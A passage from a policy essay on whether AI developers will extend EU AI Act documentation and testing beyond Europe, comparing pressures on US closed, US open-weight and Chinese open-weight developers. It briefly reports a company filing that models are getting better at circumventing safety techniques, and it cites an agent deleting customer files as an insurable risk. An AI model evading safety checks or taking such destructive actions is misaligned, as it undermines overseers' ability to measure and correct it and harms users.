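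Causation will often be hard to prove. A model's contribution to an epidemic may be impossible to trace, and a victim in Brazil would have to sue there or persuade an American court to hear the case. Damages also stop deterring a company once they exceed what it could pay. Negligence law is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that the Code's Safety and Security chapter mainly covers.

### Investors and insurers

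Companies that sell shares to the American public have to describe the risks of their business, and investors can sue over statements that are materially false or misleading. Executives need records to support what they sign. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

Some of these warnings overlap with what developers are expected to evaluate under the Code. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It said models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Anthropic will have to keep measuring alignment to repeat or revise such statements in later filings, probably with the same tests it runs for the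 AI Office.

A company can satisfy securities law by accurately warning investors that its product might cause a catastrophe, then sell the shares and change nothing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and thinks AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The complaint seems right as a description of the law's limits, because a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares.

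Anthropic's shareholders would also find it hard to demand stricter practice. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust generally elects most of the board, and a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on other stockholder matters. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. This gives managers room to spend money on safety against shareholders' wishes, but it also leaves managers to decide whether to do so.

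Insurers could ask for evidence of good practice before they sell a policy. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, a second check when staff log in. No law had required most of those companies to use it. Insurers of AI risk might similarly ask for evaluation results or an incident log, and the Code's documents would be a convenient way to provide them.

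Many insurers now prefer to avoid covering AI risks. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard American policy forms to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers might still demand better records for smaller risks, such as bad advice from a chatbot or an agent that deletes a customer's files. There is no good evidence yet that they have made any frontier developer follow the Code.

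### Reasons to write less down

American courts let each side in a lawsuit demand relevant documents from the other, so a candid safety report is a legal risk to the company that holds it. Copyright suits show how expensive such records can be. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, in which its records of how it had obtained millions of pirated books were central. Developers that saw this happen will be reluctant to list their sources of training data, which probably helps explain why the public summaries name so few websites.

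Fear of lawsuits gives a developer outside the EU market a strong reason never to write a safety report, but gives one inside it a weaker reason to keep its report from others. A developer that sells in Europe has to write a Model Report, and a court in San Francisco may then order it to produce its own copy. Using the same report for customers elsewhere adds less legal exposure than writing it did. Fear of lawsuits may also make the reports bland. For example, staff can route the most sensitive discussions through lawyers and claim legal privilege. Deleting old records is riskier, since courts punish companies that destroy evidence when they already expect a lawsuit.

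Trade secrets give firms a stronger reason not to publish documentation than not to keep it. Anthropic says in its filing that outsiders have tried to copy its models, including by systematically querying them and learning from the answers, and that a copy might lack the original's safety controls (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). A detailed public account of a model's training or filters could help such imitators, while an internal log would help them only if someone stole it.

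The Center for AI Policy, an American think tank, forecast in *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) that large American companies would mostly follow the Act at home, to avoid training a model twice. It saw delay from evaluations as the main reason a company might sell separate products in separate markets, but called this a "tenuous incentive". It thought companies might save a little by skipping incident tracking and cybersecurity outside the EU, but not enough to justify the complexity.

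The forecast was right about the cost of training twice, but it may have underestimated competition. According to Zhou, Anthropic now warns investors that tighter rules in the West could let rivals in less regulated places develop and launch products faster. A developer that believes this will worry about every week spent on testing, even if it would never train a second model to avoid the tests.

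Disclosure can also attract regulators. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company as expecting "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. The complaint is self-serving, but the FTC did send its first demands to two companies that had published accounts of their accidents. The accidents were serious, so the FTC also had good reason to send them.

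A company that discloses a lot has some reason to want a law that makes everyone disclose, because competitors could otherwise gain an advantage by withholding information. Lansing cites a Politico report that Anthropic has been promoting its own bill in Congress, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing sees this as an attempt to keep control of the rules. That may be so, but a binding law would also stop competitors from gaining that advantage.

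### Three developers

The strength of each pressure depends on what a company sells, where it sells, and whether an American court has jurisdiction over the company. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Pressure | US company, closed model, large EU sales | US company releasing weights | Chinese company releasing weights, little EU revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers want documents | Strong | Weak: most users have no contract | Weak, unless a cloud provider insists |
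| Consumer-protection law | Strong for published promises | Strong for published promises | Weak; easier to use against American adopters |
| Negligence suits | Moderate | Moderate, but harder to trace the harm | Weak |
| Investors and insurers | Moderate | Moderate | Weak in the US and Europe |
| Fear that records will surface in court | Strong | Strong, above all for training data | Weak |
| Cost of delay | High | High | High |

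A US company that sells access to a closed model already keeps the records the EU requires, and they cover the same model it sells everywhere. Its business customers can ask for those records, and it would struggle to explain to an American jury why it had protected Europeans better than Americans. Anthropic is a reasonable example, since about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, although the EU accounts for only part of that.

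A frontier AI company will probably keep one technical file, one set of evaluations and one incident log for the whole world, provided it continues to sell the same model everywhere and the AI Office penalizes poor record-keeping. Customers outside Europe should get fuller documents as more of them request these in their contracts, most likely around December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin. Reports to other governments will remain rare unless a law requires them.

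This prediction would be wrong if, in 2028, the company still offered its AI Act documents only to EU customers after large customers elsewhere had asked for them. It would be even more wrong if the company began launching models outside Europe before finishing the tests it ran for the AI Office. Customers would know whether they had been offered the documents. Others could detect the early launches by comparing launch dates with test dates, if the company publishes them.

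A US company may release its model's weights, as Meta did with Llama. Anyone can download them, so most users have no contract that lets them demand anything from the developer, and the developer can't see what they do with the model. A company that adapts the weights into a new model may need to document its changes under the AI Act. Teichmann explains that the company should be able to rely on the original developer's documents for the rest. If those documents are poor, it can complain only to the developer, which it isn't paying.

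Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable* that the Brussels effect fails for free, open models because the developer loses no revenue when Europeans stop using them and can't withdraw them anyway. That is true of the download, but an American company like Meta earns a great deal in Europe from other products, and the maximum fine is a share of its worldwide turnover. The EU therefore still has plenty of leverage over the company, though very little over copies of the model.

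Public documents for an open-weight model will be the same everywhere, because developers post one model card alongside one set of weights. Testing before release should also converge if the model is in the Act's systemic-risk tier, which does not exempt open-weight models, and if its licence does not exclude Europe. Monitoring after release will stay poor in every country. Developers will keep their descriptions of training data vague for as long as authors can use a precise list of works against them in court.

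Two things would count against this. The company might routinely bar Europeans from its best open models and publish less detailed safety reports for those models than for its other releases, which would mean it found avoiding the Act cheaper than complying. Or it might publish a full list of its training sources while copyright suits were still pending, which would show that fear of litigation matters less than it appears to.

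**A Chinese company releasing weights with little EU revenue.** *Free, Open, and Untouchable* describes DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as operating "entirely beyond the reach of the EU". The closest precedent is Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company. It has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five European regulators, which have no power over its operations. Cerqueira Da Costa also reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences and 88% are available in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic training data. He gives no source for these figures, so they are best treated as rough.

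Events since that article appeared in April 2026 make the claim look too strong. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have published training summaries without signing the Code. Alibaba has apparently neither published a summary nor signed. A summary takes little work, and these companies may hope to sell cloud services or paid access in Europe later. Publishing one doesn't show that they will also accept outside evaluators or send the AI Office a Model Report. Both take far more work and reveal things that a summary does not.

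American companies that use these models could put more pressure on the developers than Brussels does. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. If something goes wrong, an American company that runs Qwen on its own servers has no developer in California to sue or question, and Chinese law restricts what a company may send from China to a foreign court. The FTC and injured customers would pursue the American company instead. If that company also sells in Europe, it may need information about the model that the developer has never published.

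Some of these companies will do their own tests. Others will use a cloud provider such as Amazon, which hosts both Chinese and American models and has its own European business to protect. Such a provider could refuse to list a model that lacks an evaluation report, and it has more bargaining power than any single start-up. But most adopters chose Chinese models because they are cheap and work well, and those who can download the weights for free can bypass the provider's requirements.

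Chinese open-weight developers will therefore probably publish the documents that are cheap to produce and skip the expensive tests, unless a cloud provider insists on the tests, European revenue becomes important or the Chinese government requires something similar. This prediction would be wrong if Alibaba signed the Safety and Security chapter, or published outside tests for biological and cyber risks that met the Code's standard, while its European sales were still small and no large customer or government had asked it to. If DeepSeek stopped publishing summaries for new models, even the prediction about cheap documents would have been too optimistic.
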